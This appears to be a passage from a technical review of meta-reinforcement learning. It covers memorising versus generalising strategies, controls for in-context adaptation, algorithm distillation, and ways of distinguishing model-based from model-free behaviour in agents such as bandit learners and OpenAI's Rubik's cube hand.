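Moving the agent to a random position and direction every ten steps raised the headroom in the wind task to 0.411, which suggests that its position had provided much of the evidence. Smirnov and colleagues tested one-step prediction under random actions and trained no policies. Their results are enough to put a memoryless policy on the list for these environments, but they don't measure how much reward it would earn.

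A fixed habit can also explain part of an agent's success. After long experience of a maze, a meta-trained agent outperformed standard Q-learning, which *From Memories to Maps* (2025) attributes to a learned prior over actions.

### Memorising or generalising

Whether a network stores its training tasks or learns to infer new ones depends on how many tasks it sees and how long it trains. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for which of the two it does. The evidence comes from transformers trained to predict the next item in a sequence, without actions or rewards.

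They trained networks on only $D$ tasks drawn from a broad distribution, in three settings. In one, each task was an urn with its own mix of coloured balls, and the network predicted the next draw from the previous ones. The other two were linear regression and the classification of noisy items. In each setting, they compared the network with two ideal predictors. The memorising predictor assumes that the current task is one of the $D$ training tasks and averages their predictions, weighted by how likely each task is. The generalising predictor allows for every task in the broad distribution.

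Suppose there are only two training urns, one with 90 percent red balls and the other with 20 percent. After a single red ball, the memorising predictor gives red a 77 percent chance on the next draw, and the generalising predictor gives it 67 percent. If a new urn then produces five red balls in ten draws, the generalising predictor gives red a 50 percent chance on the next draw. The memorising predictor gives it 24 percent, because it assigns nearly all its probability to the urn with 20 percent red balls.

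Wurgaft and colleagues model the network's output as a weighted average of the two predictors. The logarithm of the odds in favour of memorising, after $N$ training steps, is

$$\eta(N, D) = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L(D) - \Delta K(D)^{\beta}$$

The first term measures fit. $\Delta L(D)$ is how much lower the memorising predictor's average loss on the training tasks is than the generalising predictor's. This advantage counts for more as training goes on, but with diminishing returns, described by the exponent $1-\alpha$. The constant $\gamma$ sets the scale.

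The second term measures complexity and stands for $\log 2 \cdot (K_M^{\beta} - K_G^{\beta})$, where $K_M$ and $K_G$ are the lengths of the shortest programs that implement the memorising and generalising predictors. No procedure can compute these lengths exactly, so Wurgaft and colleagues compressed the code and data for each predictor and used the resulting file sizes. The memorising predictor has to store every training task, so its size grows with $D$. The exponent $\beta$ sets how heavily the network penalises complexity.

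With few tasks, the formula predicts memorising. As $D$ grows, the stored list gets longer and its advantage in fit shrinks, so generalising becomes more likely at a given length of training. With a moderate number of tasks, the network should generalise first and memorise later, because the evidence for the better-fitting predictor keeps accumulating while the complexity penalty stays the same. Setting $\eta$ to zero gives the training time at which the switch happens:

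$$N^*(D) = \left[\frac{\Delta K(D)^{\beta}}{\gamma\,\Delta L(D)}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

If $\alpha$ were 0.5, doubling the complexity penalty would quadruple the time to the switch. When there are so many tasks that the two predictors nearly agree, $\Delta L$ approaches zero and the switch may never happen.

The transformers followed this pattern. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted only $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ to part of the training runs, and the formula predicted the network's outputs under conditions they had left out. Across 72 comparisons with different network widths, context lengths and task sizes, the formula explained on average 97 percent of the variance in linear regression and agreed with the network on 92 percent of classifications. For the urns, the rank correlation was 0.97. Wider networks memorised more, and their fitted $\beta$ was smaller.

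Wurgaft and colleagues saw a slow drift towards memorising even with many different training tasks. In 2023, Raventós and colleagues had found that transformers trained on linear regression began to solve new problems once the number of training tasks passed a threshold. The drift conflicts with their claim that, above this threshold, longer training only brings the network closer to the generalising predictor. The threshold therefore depends on when training stops.

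The range of the training tasks matters as well as their number. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) represents linear tasks as points on a sphere and draws the training tasks from a cap around one pole. Transformers solved tasks near the opposite pole only when the cap extended about 120 degrees from its centre, whatever the dimension of the tasks. So you can train a network on unlimited different tasks and it may still learn a strategy that works on only part of the range.

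For Wang and colleagues' bandit agents, a stored list of the 20,000 pairs of payout probabilities from training would give almost the same predictions as counting wins and losses. The agents are unlikely to have memorised individual pairs, though. A much more serious rival is a rule that works only for the kind of pair they saw in training, such as the running tally on linked arms.

### Tests in reinforcement learning

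In reinforcement learning, a similar trade-off appears between return and complexity. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, analysed an idealised Bayesian learner that favours the policies with the lowest value of

$$F \approx nG + \lambda \log n$$

where $n$ is the number of episodes, $G$ is the regret per episode and $\lambda$ measures complexity. A policy has a low $\lambda$ if a large region of nearby weights performs about as well. A simple policy can win when $n$ is small, but since $n$ grows faster than $\log n$, the policy with less regret eventually replaces it.

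They tested this on an agent that had to reach a piece of cheese in an 11-by-11 grid. In their main runs, they put the cheese in the top-left corner with probability 0.4, and otherwise it could be anywhere. The agent typically went through three long phases during training. It first moved up or left at random, then headed for the corner, passing through the cheese if it was on the way, and finally went straight to the cheese. Over 25 training runs, the average estimates of $\lambda$ in these phases were 28, 126 and 329.

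The agent had no memory and saw the whole grid, so this is not a test of meta-RL. The proof also relies on conditions that hold for deterministic environments but often fail in random ones, and its link to ordinary gradient training is still a conjecture. The lesson that carries over is that the simpler strategy does not always generalise. It worked on new tasks in Wurgaft and colleagues' experiments, but here it led the agent to the wrong place. If the cheese is always in the corner during training, "go to the corner" and "go to the cheese" earn exactly the same reward, and agents trained this way go to the corner even after the cheese has moved. Elliott and colleagues also saw $\lambda$ fall gradually during the last phase while the policy barely changed, so the weights behind a policy can keep changing after its behaviour has settled.

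Meta-RL studies more often test for memorising by measuring success on tasks left out of training. *METTA* reports success rates up to about 40 percentage points above those of other methods on unseen families of robot tasks. It also reports that the agent's internal representations of test tasks lie close to those of related training tasks, and presents this as a sign of generalisation beyond memorisation. But the task-matching shortcut that Moeini and colleagues describe would produce the same pattern. An agent using that shortcut could also succeed on the new families if they were similar enough to the training families. *Temporal Consistency Improves Generalization in Contextual Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that more diverse training environments improved test performance, but entirely new environments remained difficult for every method it compared. The improvement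 fits the formula's prediction about diversity, but a task-matching agent would also improve if it had more training tasks to match against.

### Rules and the statistics they leave behind

Success on new tasks is even less informative when the same rules generated the training tasks, because the agent may have learned either the rules or the statistical patterns they produce. Kumar, Dasgupta and colleagues built control tasks to distinguish these possibilities in *Meta-Learning of Structured Task Distributions in Humans and Machines* (2020).

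Each task was a 7-by-7 board of covered tiles with one red tile showing. The player had to uncover all the other red tiles while uncovering as few blue ones as possible. Simple rules, applied repeatedly, arranged the red tiles into one of three shapes:

- A chain grows in a straight line, by one tile at each end.
- A tree branches at right angles and never contains a solid two-by-two block.
- A loop is made of two-by-two blocks.

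After each step, the shape stopped growing with probability one half.

To make the control boards, Kumar and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict the colour of a hidden tile from all the others, and it was about 99 percent accurate. They then started from random boards and redrew each tile in turn from the network's predicted probabilities, going over the whole board 20 times. These boards looked similar to the rule-based ones but usually broke the rules. The two sets did not differ significantly in the balance of red and blue tiles, or in how often neighbouring tiles or groups of three matched.

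The agent was a recurrent network like the one Wang and colleagues had used, trained on reward for a million episodes. It gained a point for each red tile and lost one for each blue tile, with a bonus of ten for the last red tile. Separate agents trained on the rule-made boards and the control boards, and each was then tested on new boards of the kind it had trained on. Fifty people, 25 for each kind of board, played the same 24 test boards without training.

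| Comparison | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Boards with fewer mistakes | Rule-made (p < 0.0001) | Control (p < 0.0001) |
| Success in the second half of a rule-made board | Rose (p < 0.0001) | Fell |
| Success in the second half of a control board | Did not rise | Rose (p = 0.0014) |
| Control boards that happened to obey the rules | Easier than other control boards (p < 0.0001) | No significant difference |

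A player who infers the rule should make most of their mistakes early, while working out the shape. People did this on the boards generated by a rule. In one example, once people recognised a chain, they uncovered only tiles along its line, while the agents kept trying tiles beside it. The agents' success fell in the second half of these boards, when knowing the rule would have helped most.

People made fewer mistakes than these agents on both kinds of board, so the agents might just have been poor players. Kumar and colleagues then replaced the network's first layer with a convolutional one, which processes neighbouring tiles together. The new agent beat people on the control boards but still lost to them on the rule-made ones (p < 0.0001 for both). This result rules out a general lack of skill and suggests that the agents relied on statistics, while people used the rules.

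Each agent was tested only on the kind of board it had trained on. The higher score on control boards therefore shows that those boards were easier for such a network to learn, but it doesn't show what the other agent had learned from the rules. The falling success rate within rule-made boards is more direct evidence.

The method for making the control boards may also have favoured the agents. If the tile-predicting network had been perfect, redrawing tiles on a valid board would always have given another valid board. The control boards therefore break the rules partly because the network didn't fully learn those rules, and other neural networks may find such boards easy. Matching three simple statistics doesn't rule this out. The agent also saw every uncovered tile at each step, so it needed little memory, and the result is better evidence of how it read the board than of what it remembered.

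*Disentangling Abstraction from Statistical Pattern Matching in Human and Machine Learning* (Kumar, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison with 800 people and eight rules, including symmetry, copied shapes and pyramids. Overall, people again did better on the rule-made boards, and agents again did better on the controls. Three other architectures, including a transformer, also did better overall on the controls. However, the recurrent agents did better on the rule-made boards when the shapes were rectangles or crosses, and people showed no significant difference on symmetry. A network of this kind can therefore benefit from some rules, and a result for one rule may not hold for another.

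The follow-up also examined single choices on partly uncovered boards. On one symmetrical board, the agent favoured a tile that had to be blue by symmetry, while most people chose one that had to be red. This is stronger evidence than an average score that the agent wasn't following the rule, because an agent following it would not choose that tile. But the boards came from rules on which the agents had done especially badly, so they don't show how common such errors are.

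These experiments also show that program length is a limited measure of complexity. All eight rules are short to describe, yet most of the agents did better without them. How simple a rule is for a network depends on the network's architecture, as the convolutional layer showed. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that their assumed link between program length and the difficulty of learning a strategy is a crucial limitation of their account.

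### What theory proves about emergence

Mathematical proofs can sometimes show that a particular learning algorithm is among the best solutions for a training setup. Wang, Chandra and Zhang (2025), in *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, did this for policy evaluation, where the network predicts future reward under a fixed policy and chooses no actions. The candidate algorithm is temporal-difference (TD) learning, which adjusts each prediction towards the next reward plus the discounted prediction for the next state:

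$$w \leftarrow w + \sum_i \left(R_{i+1} + \gamma\, w^\top \phi_{i+1} - w^\top \phi_i\right)\phi_i$$

Here $\phi_i$ is a list of numbers describing state $i$, $w$ holds the current estimate and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Earlier work showed that a transformer with certain weights carries out one such update in each layer. Wang, Chandra and Zhang proved that these weights reach the global minimum of a pretraining loss as the number of layers goes to infinity. This loss is the size of the average update that training would make.

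The proof assumes a simplified transformer with linear attention, the same weights in every layer and many weights fixed at zero. The transformer's input lists every state along with the exact average of what follows it, which an agent exploring a new task would not have. The TD weights bring the loss to its global minimum of zero, but so would any other weights of the permitted form that gave exact predictions with finite gradients. The proof therefore does not rule out rival strategies.

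In experiments with a 30-layer network and 20,000 randomly generated tasks, the learned weights closely matched the TD pattern on average over 20 runs, which is some evidence that training finds the TD solution. The weights matched even when the training targets were complete observed returns instead of TD targets, so the network was not just reproducing the algorithm used to train it.

*Convergence and Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Chain of Thought* (Xie, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to a single layer that feeds its output back in as input. Each pass performs one TD update on a recorded run of experience, and the error shrinks geometrically to a floor that depends on the length of the record. This removes the need for a complete list of states. However, the proof that TD weights minimise the loss assumes that all training data come from a single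 process with a fixed policy. Weights tuned to that process could reach the same answer in fewer updates without increasing the loss. In the experiments, Xie and colleagues trained on 5,000 different processes with every weight free to change, and the TD pattern still appeared.

In *From Policy Evaluation to Off-Policy Control*, Mo, Zhao and Kong (2026) studied Q-learning, a method for choosing actions that estimates each action's value by assuming the best action will follow. They proved that training converges to weights that implement a smoothed version of Q-learning if the weights start close enough and the tasks are diverse enough. Many different settings of the weights carry out the same update. In the worst case, the number of training steps grows with the fifth power of the sharpness of the choice between actions, so making the choice twice as sharp takes 32 times as many steps. But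 a Q-learning teacher supplied the training targets, which makes this closer to algorithm distillation than to training on reward. None of these three proofs covers a network that learns to choose actions from reward alone, so for such a network the rivals stay on the list until a separating history makes them act differently.

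## Check that the agent adapts in context at all

Before separating rival strategies, a researcher should check that the agent's behaviour depends on its history in the first place. A return that rises during an episode is weak evidence of this. The agent may have moved into an easier position, or the hardest tasks may have ended early and dropped out of the average. Five controls deal with such explanations:

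| Control | What the researcher does | Explanation it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze the weights | Sets the learning rate to zero before testing | The outer loop is still training the agent |
| Use held-out tasks | Tests on tasks that were absent from training | The agent recalls stored solutions |
| Withhold the reward input | Removes or replaces the rewards that the agent observes | The agent relies on other clues or on habit |
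| Reset the memory mid-task | Returns the memory to its starting state and leaves the rest alone | The agent's position has improved, or the task has become easier |
| Change the task without warning | Alters the hidden facts and leaves the memory alone | The agent improves on a fixed schedule, whatever it observes |

### Bandits and Harlow's monkeys

Wang and colleagues froze their bandit agents' weights during testing, and when the arms were independent, new episodes almost always had new reward probabilities. In the easiest linked-arm version, though, one arm gave a reward 90 percent of the time and the other 10 percent, so there were only two possible tasks. Every test episode repeated a task from training, so the second control, testing on new tasks, was unavailable.

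Without the reward input, performance dropped to chance on all the bandits, including the easiest, and on a task where the first choice leads, with some randomness, to one of two states that give rewards at different rates. On a bandit whose arms are equally likely to be the good one, no policy can beat chance without seeing rewards. A better score would have meant that something else revealed the good arm, such as a faulty random generator that made the left arm the good one more often, so the control checks the experiment as much as the agent. The control is more informative when observations could also reveal the hidden fact, because the agent might then do well without rewards.

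Deleting the reward input from a trained agent measures how much that agent relies on it, but the agent may fail merely because the input now looks unlike anything in training. Training a second agent without the input avoids this problem, but it measures how much any agent can earn without seeing its rewards. *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?* (2026), which studies models that predict participants' choices, distinguishes deleting an input, replacing it with a placeholder and permuting it. Its main method keeps each participant's choices but pairs them with another participant's rewards. Doing the same with a bandit agent would break the link between each pull and its result while keeping the input familiar.

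Held-out tasks matter more when tasks contain things the agent could recognise. In 1949 the psychologist Harry Harlow let monkeys choose repeatedly between two objects, one of which always covered food. After many pairs, the monkeys needed only one choice to learn which object in a new pair covered the food. Wang and colleagues turned this into a task on a simulated screen. Two photographs appeared side by side in random order for up to ten trials. Choosing one always gave a reward of 1, and choosing the other always gave −1. The first choice is a guess that earns 0 on average, so a perfect player averages a total of 9 over ten trials.

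The test photographs came from a set of 1,000 that the agent had never seen in training. From the second trial onward, it always chose the rewarded photograph, whether its first guess had been right or wrong. This shows that the agent adapted after a single trial, and it rules out stored values for particular photographs, a preference for one side, and a habit of repeating the first choice. But the result doesn't require an elaborate learning algorithm, since an agent could do the same by remembering one photograph and its result, then staying with it after a reward and switching after a penalty.

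The trial-by-trial result also doesn't describe every agent that the setup produced, since it came from one agent with stacked recurrent layers. Wang and colleagues trained each of two architectures with 100 random seeds, which determine the starting weights and other random choices in training. With the best settings, 43 percent of seeds reached the highest possible performance in the architecture with stacked recurrent layers, and 26 percent did in the one with a single layer. Because most seeds fell short in both architectures, a researcher has to run the controls on the particular agent being studied.

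Wang and colleagues also describe an earlier navigation experiment in which one network had no memory at all. An agent with memory took about 100 steps to find a hidden goal for the first time and about 30 on later visits in the same episode. The network without memory didn't improve this way. But it saw only the current image, while the agent with memory also received its last action and reward, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of memory.

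Results from changing the task without warning need careful interpretation if the task never changed during training. Suppose a bandit agent has pulled the left arm 40 times, won 36 times, and never tried the right arm. The left arm then stops paying. If the agent assumes payout rates are fixed, its estimate for the left arm is 37/42, or 88 percent, and it takes 33 losses in a row to bring this below the 50 percent it estimates for the untried right arm. A Bayes-optimal agent with many pulls left would switch somewhat sooner, to learn about the right arm, but it could still seem slow to adapt. Slow recovery is therefore poor evidence against adaptation unless the researcher knows how fast an ideal agent would recover.

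### A robot hand in changing physics

The best-known use of the last two controls is in OpenAI's *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019), which trained a recurrent network to manipulate the cube with a five-fingered mechanical hand. Standard software worked out the solution, and the network had to carry out each step by either flipping the cube to bring another face to the top or rotating the top face a quarter turn.

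The network trained entirely in simulation, on about 13,000 years of experience. It received reward for moving closer to the current goal, plus 5 for reaching it, and lost 20 for dropping the cube. No term in the reward depended directly on the cube's size, its mass, the friction of the fingers or gravity, all of which varied between episodes.

A procedure called automatic domain randomization controlled this variation. It began with one simulated world, calibrated to the real robot, then repeatedly set one physical parameter to the edge of its current range and measured performance. The range grew if the policy did well enough there and shrank if it did badly. The policy received noisy readings of the fingertips and the cube, but neither the physical parameters nor its own reward. Any evidence about the physics had to come from how the cube moved, so withholding reward would have been pointless.

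In OpenAI's *Solving Rubik's Cube with a robot hand* (2019), the team expected adaptation because a network of limited size cannot store a solution for every simulated world, and because they assumed that no single fixed policy would work in all of them. The second premise is doubtful, because a memoryless policy can still have most of the information it needs when the physics is randomised, as Smirnov and colleagues later found in small environments.

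To test for adaptation, Akkaya and colleagues ran 10,000 simulated trials of up to 50 flips and disturbed them after the 10th and 30th flips. In undisturbed trials, the time per flip settled at about 4 seconds, roughly 1.6 seconds less than the first flip took. Failures were also most common early on.

Resetting the memory made the next flip slower, and the times then fell again. The delay was much smaller than at the start of a trial, and the failure rate stayed close to zero. Akkaya and colleagues explain that the cube was already well placed in the hand by then. Part of the 1.6 seconds must therefore come from the cube's position rather than from what the network had learned about the physics. The policy probably also needed memory of recent readings to estimate how fast the cube was moving, because it did not observe speeds directly. A network that used its memory only for this would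 also do worse after a reset, but it should recover within a fraction of a second.

In other trials the experimenters drew new physical parameters but kept the policy's memory. Flips again slowed and then sped up, but failures were more common than after a memory reset. Akkaya and colleagues suggest that the policy was still making movements suited to the old physics. That is plausible, but a sudden change in the cube's size or friction could make any policy lose its grip on the cube. Changing the physics and wiping the memory together would help separate these explanations. If outdated memory is the problem, wiping it should prevent some of the failures.

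The policy adjusted more slowly when a random joint was disabled. When the joint was broken from the start, the policy kept improving over all 50 flips but never matched its performance with a healthy hand. When the joint broke partway through, failures jumped and then declined, but performance never quite reached that of a hand broken from the start. Akkaya and colleagues suggest that the network may have settled into expectations it could no longer revise, or that it may have had less experience of the broken joint.

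The time averages include only trials that reached 50 flips, because dropped trials could otherwise make a policy look as though it were adapting. Imagine a policy that never adapts and takes 4 seconds per flip in half the simulated worlds and 7 in the rest. Its average is 5.5 seconds at first. If it drops the cube early in all the slower worlds, the average over the remaining trials falls to 4, even though the policy hasn't learned anything. Failure rates can't be restricted in the same way, because they have to include the trials that failed. Falling times are therefore better evidence of adaptation here than falling failure rates.

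The team also looked for the cube's physical parameters in the network's memory. They trained small networks, called probes, to predict from that memory whether each parameter was above or below its average. Accuracy began near 50 percent, which is chance, and rose above 80 percent for the cube's size. For its mass, accuracy in the Rubik's cube policy stayed between 50 and 60 percent, perhaps because mass matters less for careful handling. Another probe predicted which of eight equal ranges the cube's size fell in. Its uncertainty started at the 3 bits of a random guess and fell by 0.9 bits in under 5 seconds, about the time of the first flip. That is nearly equivalent to narrowing eight possible ranges to four. However, a successful probe doesn't establish that the policy acts on the information.

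In a simpler block-turning task, a probe for the block's size was 68 percent accurate on the policy trained with the narrowest range of physics and 83 percent accurate on the one trained with the widest. The policies with wider ranges had also trained for longer, so the wider range may not be the only cause of the difference.

The disturbance tests all took place in simulation. On the real robot, OpenAI reported that the best policy completed a sequence of 43 flips and rotations in 2 of 10 trials, and at least half of it in 6. Those trials used a cube with built-in sensors that measured the angles of its faces. When the system had to read the angles from camera images, it completed half the sequence in 2 trials and never completed all of it. The real hand also kept working in a rubber glove and with some fingers tied together, but OpenAI did not measure its performance under those conditions.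 A robust policy could pass such tests without adapting, so the simulated resets and changes of physics are stronger evidence of adaptation.

### Algorithm distillation and the copying objection

Algorithm distillation trains a transformer on another algorithm's learning records. With the history $h_t$ now stretching over several episodes, the loss is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{n}\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta\big(a_t^{(n)} \mid h_t^{(n)}\big)$$

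where $n$ numbers the recorded training runs. Nothing in this loss asks for a high return. Laskin and colleagues nevertheless claimed that the model learns to do reinforcement learning in its context, and that it does so with less data than the algorithm it imitates.

Their simplest navigation task, Dark Room, is a 9-by-9 grid with an invisible goal. The agent starts each 20-step episode in the centre, sees only its own coordinates, and gets a reward of 1 for every step at the goal. The goal doesn't move between episodes. With its weights frozen, the distilled model started poorly on a new goal and improved over many episodes until it was close to optimal.

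Laskin and colleagues supported their claim with several comparisons. A transformer trained only on expert play, with equally long contexts, did not improve in most of the environments. The distilled model needed a context of two to four episodes to become nearly optimal. It also improved on held-out tasks when it had been trained on enough others. In Dark Key-to-Door, the agent must find an invisible key and then an invisible door, which gives 81² = 6,561 possible tasks. Models trained on 18 tasks or fewer did not improve on new ones, those trained on 37 to 151 improved somewhat, and those trained on 1,212 or 2,424 did best.

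These held-out tasks were new combinations of familiar parts. If the 2,000 or so training tasks in the main experiment were spread evenly, each square held the key about 25 times. The test rules out a stored route for each task, but it doesn't show that the model could learn a different kind of task.

Some AI safety researchers took the results as strong evidence of mesa-optimisation. One critic replied that the curves could be explained by a much simpler rule, which is to go back to where a reward occurred if the context contains one, and otherwise wander like a beginner. In Dark Room, one reward reveals all there is to know about the task. The goal is 4.4 steps from the centre on average, so an agent that goes straight there and stays collects about 16 rewards in 20 steps, and no algorithm can do better once the goal is known. The rule and a full reinforcement-learning algorithm could differ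 in how they search before that, but you can't tell them apart from the final level of the curve.

The critic also attributed the failure of expert imitation to the training data. Expert records contain almost only successful episodes, so the transformer gets almost no examples of what to do when a reward doesn't arrive. It may then keep walking to a goal position from its training data. If so, the comparison shows that training needs examples of failure as well as success, and learning the simple rule would require them too.

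Others in the discussion raised points in the paper's favour. One noted that the paper also includes a much larger environment, a water maze seen through camera images. The goal there can be anywhere, so the model can't have stored a route to every possible location. But the goal is fixed within a task and the agent always starts in the centre, so one success again reveals most of what the agent needs to know. Another thought the result might come partly from copying and partly from the model having distilled something of the algorithm.

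A bandit experiment in the paper goes a little further. The reward was more likely under odd-numbered arms 95 percent of the time in training, and under even-numbered arms 95 percent of the time in testing. The distilled model did nearly as well as UCB, the algorithm it had imitated, so it can't have relied on a stored preference for odd arms. A rule of repeating whichever arm has paid would also carry over to the even arms, although it would lose reward when payouts are noisy.

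Laskin and colleagues attribute the distilled model's higher speed to the way they recorded the data. In one experiment, they kept only every tenth episode, which turned 2,000 episodes of gradual improvement into 200 of faster improvement. A model that imitates this record will learn faster than the original algorithm without having discovered a better method.

Later work makes it more likely that some distillation occurs. *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for In-Context Model-Based Planning* (2025) reports that such models tend to reproduce the source algorithm's suboptimal behaviour. A model that only copied successes would not do this, though the critic had allowed that the model might also imitate a beginner's incompetence. In *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, Wu, Wang and Yao (2026) prove that a transformer can approximate a broad class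 of interactive learning algorithms over a fixed number of steps, and train transformers to carry out three of them. This makes Laskin and colleagues' interpretation possible but doesn't confirm it.

Laskin and colleagues did not report a test with rewards withheld or one with the goal moved mid-run. Changing the reward record would show whether the model uses rewards at all. A researcher could take a context in which the agent found the goal and move the recorded reward to another square the agent had visited. A model that uses rewards should head for the new square, while one that only copies earlier movements should return to the old goal.

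Moving the real goal would test whether the agent follows the critic's copying rule and returns to any rewarded place. If the context holds three episodes, an agent following this rule will keep visiting the old goal for about three episodes, until the rewarded ones have dropped out of the context. An agent that treats a missing reward as evidence could leave during the first episode after the move. Leaving early would be strong evidence against the copying rule, but leaving late would be ambiguous, because the goal never moved in training and a slow learning algorithm would also take time to abandon the old one.

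Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, ran the reward control on a similar claim about language models. These models often improve as a record of their earlier attempts and scores builds up in the prompt, which researchers have described as in-context reinforcement learning. Kwon and colleagues gave one model records with true scores, random scores, no scores, or reversed scores that labelled its best attempts as its worst. On two programming benchmarks and a text-based science game, the model did clearly better with any of the four records than with no record. Reversed scores led to slightly worse results than true ones on the programming tasks, but the improvement curves were otherwise much the same.

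In a second experiment, each version received the same five earlier attempts. Across 360 pairings of a programming task with one of six models, 213 showed no improvement over attempts without a record. Another 133 improved, but did at least as well with random or reversed scores as with true ones. True scores gave the best result in only 14. That count probably understates the effect of reward, because Kwon and colleagues counted ties as evidence that reward didn't matter. Ties must have been common, perhaps because several versions solved the task every time. Without ties, true scores would have come first in about a third of the 147 pairings that improved, or 49, even if the scores had made no difference. The improvement under reversed scores doesn't depend on how the pairings were classified, so it is better evidence that the model was learning mostly from something other than reward.

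## Tell rival strategies apart by behaviour

After the controls have shown that an agent adapts, researchers can compare its choices with those of candidate algorithms, each specified in enough detail to give the probability of every action after any history. Researchers can tell two candidates apart only by using histories after which the two would act differently. An agent's ordinary play may contain few such histories, but it is the easiest data to collect, so researchers often begin by fitting simple learning models to it.

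### Fitting a learning rate

Wang and colleagues told rival strategies apart with a restless bandit, in which the payout probabilities change during an episode. The probabilities of the two arms always added up to one. They jumped often in volatile episodes and rarely in stable ones, and the agent could infer which kind of episode it was in only from the rewards. Results go out of date faster in a volatile episode, so a good agent should give recent results more weight there.

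The Rescorla-Wagner rule, a standard model of animal learning, expresses this weight as a single number. It moves the estimated value $V$ of an arm towards the latest reward $r$:

$$V \leftarrow V + \alpha\,(r - V)$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far the estimate $V$ moves after each outcome. If $V$ is 0.8, a loss lowers it to 0.4 when $\alpha$ is 0.5, but only to 0.72 when $\alpha$ is 0.1. A second parameter sets how reliably the model picks the arm with the higher estimate. A third, the lapse rate, is the share of the model's choices that don't depend on the estimates.

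Wang and colleagues joined the agent's test episodes, of 100 pulls each, into blocks of ten that were all volatile or all stable. They fitted four versions of the model to each block, with the learning rate either free or fixed at 0.5, and the lapse rate either free or fixed at zero. A free parameter can only improve the fit, so they compared the versions by the Bayesian information criterion, which charges for each one:

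$$\mathrm{BIC} = k \ln n - 2 \ln L$$

Here $k$ is the number of fitted parameters, $n$ is the number of choices and $L$ is the probability the fitted model assigns to those choices. Lower scores are better. In a block of 1,000 choices, an extra parameter lowers the score only if it makes the observed choices more than about 32 times as probable.

The versions with a free learning rate fit the agent's behaviour better, and the fitted rate was higher in volatile blocks. As a control, Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis on an actual Rescorla-Wagner learner whose rate stayed at 0.5, the best fixed value for these tasks. Freeing the learning rate didn't improve the fit for this learner, and the fits recovered its rate of 0.5. So volatile data alone don't raise the fitted rate of a learner that follows this rule.

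Making the lapse rate a free parameter also improved the fit to the agent's choices. A lapse rate accounts for choices that the learning rule fails to predict, without describing a strategy behind them, so Wang and colleagues took the improvement as a sign that the agent's algorithm was not exactly Rescorla-Wagner.

The control is less reassuring if the agent used some other rule. For example, an agent might track the probability that an arm is the good one, assuming that good arms give a reward 90 percent of the time and bad ones 10 percent. One loss would lower that probability from 0.5 to 0.1, but from 0.99 only to 0.92. In stable episodes the probability is usually close to 0 or 1, so single results have little effect, while in volatile episodes it is often near 0.5 and changes much more. A Rescorla-Wagner fit could then show a higher learning rate in volatile episodes, even though the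 agent never estimated the volatility and used one update rule throughout. Fitting the same models to a Bayesian learner with a single assumed volatility would test this explanation.

### The two-step task

Neuroscientists designed the two-step task so that model-free and model-based learners should act differently after certain events. A model-free learner becomes more likely to repeat an action when reward has followed it, while a model-based learner predicts where each action leads and how much that place is worth.

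In Wang and colleagues' version, the agent chooses between two actions, each of which leads to one of two states. Action 1 leads to state A with probability 0.75 and to state B with probability 0.25, and action 2 does the reverse. The good state gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9, and the other state does so with probability 0.1. Which state is good changes at random between episodes, but the transition probabilities never change. If A is the good state, action 1 earns 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7 on average, and action 2 earns 0.3.

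Suppose the agent takes action 1, arrives in B by the rare transition and gets a reward. A model-free learner will tend to repeat action 1, because reward followed it. A model-based learner raises its estimate of B, which action 2 reaches more often, and so tends to switch. Researchers measure the stay probability, which is how often the learner repeats its first choice after each kind of trial:

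| Previous trial | Model-free control | Model-based control |
|---|---|---|
| Common transition, reward | Tends to stay | Tends to stay |
| Common transition, no reward | Tends to switch | Tends to switch |
| Rare transition, reward | Tends to stay | Tends to switch |
| Rare transition, no reward | Tends to switch | Tends to stay |

Wang and colleagues trained their network with a model-free algorithm, but its choices closely matched the model-based column. Scholl cited this experiment in the 2020 dispute as a sign of planning.

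### The same pattern without look-ahead

Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, had already described strategies that produce the model-based pattern without predicting the result of any action. Their latent-state agent keeps a belief about which state is good and follows a fixed rule from that belief to an action. With Wang and colleagues' probabilities, a reward in A changes the belief that A is good from 0.5 to

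$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.5}{0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 0.5} = 0.9$$

A missing reward in A lowers the belief to 0.1, and results in B have the opposite effect. Let the rule be to take action 1 whenever the belief is above 0.5, and action 2 whenever it is below. If the agent started with action 1, its next choice is as follows:

| Result of action 1 | Belief that A is good | Next choice |
|---|---|---|
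| Common transition to A, reward | 0.9 | Action 1 (stay) |
| Common transition to A, no reward | 0.1 | Action 2 (switch) |
| Rare transition to B, reward | 0.1 | Action 2 (switch) |
| Rare transition to B, no reward | 0.9 | Action 1 (stay) |

All four choices match model-based control, even though the agent never uses the transition probabilities. These were the same in every training episode, so the outer loop could store the right action for each belief in the weights.

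Longer histories don't help either. Let $b$ be the belief that A is good. State A then pays 0.1 + 0.8$b$ on average and state B pays 0.9 − 0.8$b$. A planner that looks ahead from this belief finds that action 1 is better than action 2 by

$$0.5\,\big[(0.1 + 0.8b) - (0.9 - 0.8b)\big] = 0.4\,(2b - 1)$$

This is positive exactly when $b$ is above 0.5, so the planner and the fixed rule choose the same action after every history that favours one state. No history in this version of the task separates them, so collecting more trials would not help to tell them apart.

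In simulations with ten sessions of 10,000 trials, Akam and colleagues could distinguish their latent-state agent from a model-based one by fitting both models to the choices. But the model-based agent estimated the value of each state separately, while the latent-state agent treated a reward in one state as evidence against the other. The fits may therefore have distinguished the agents by how they learned rather than by whether they looked ahead. Akam and colleagues also expected the comparison to be harder with real data, which are scarcer and may come from a mixture of strategies.

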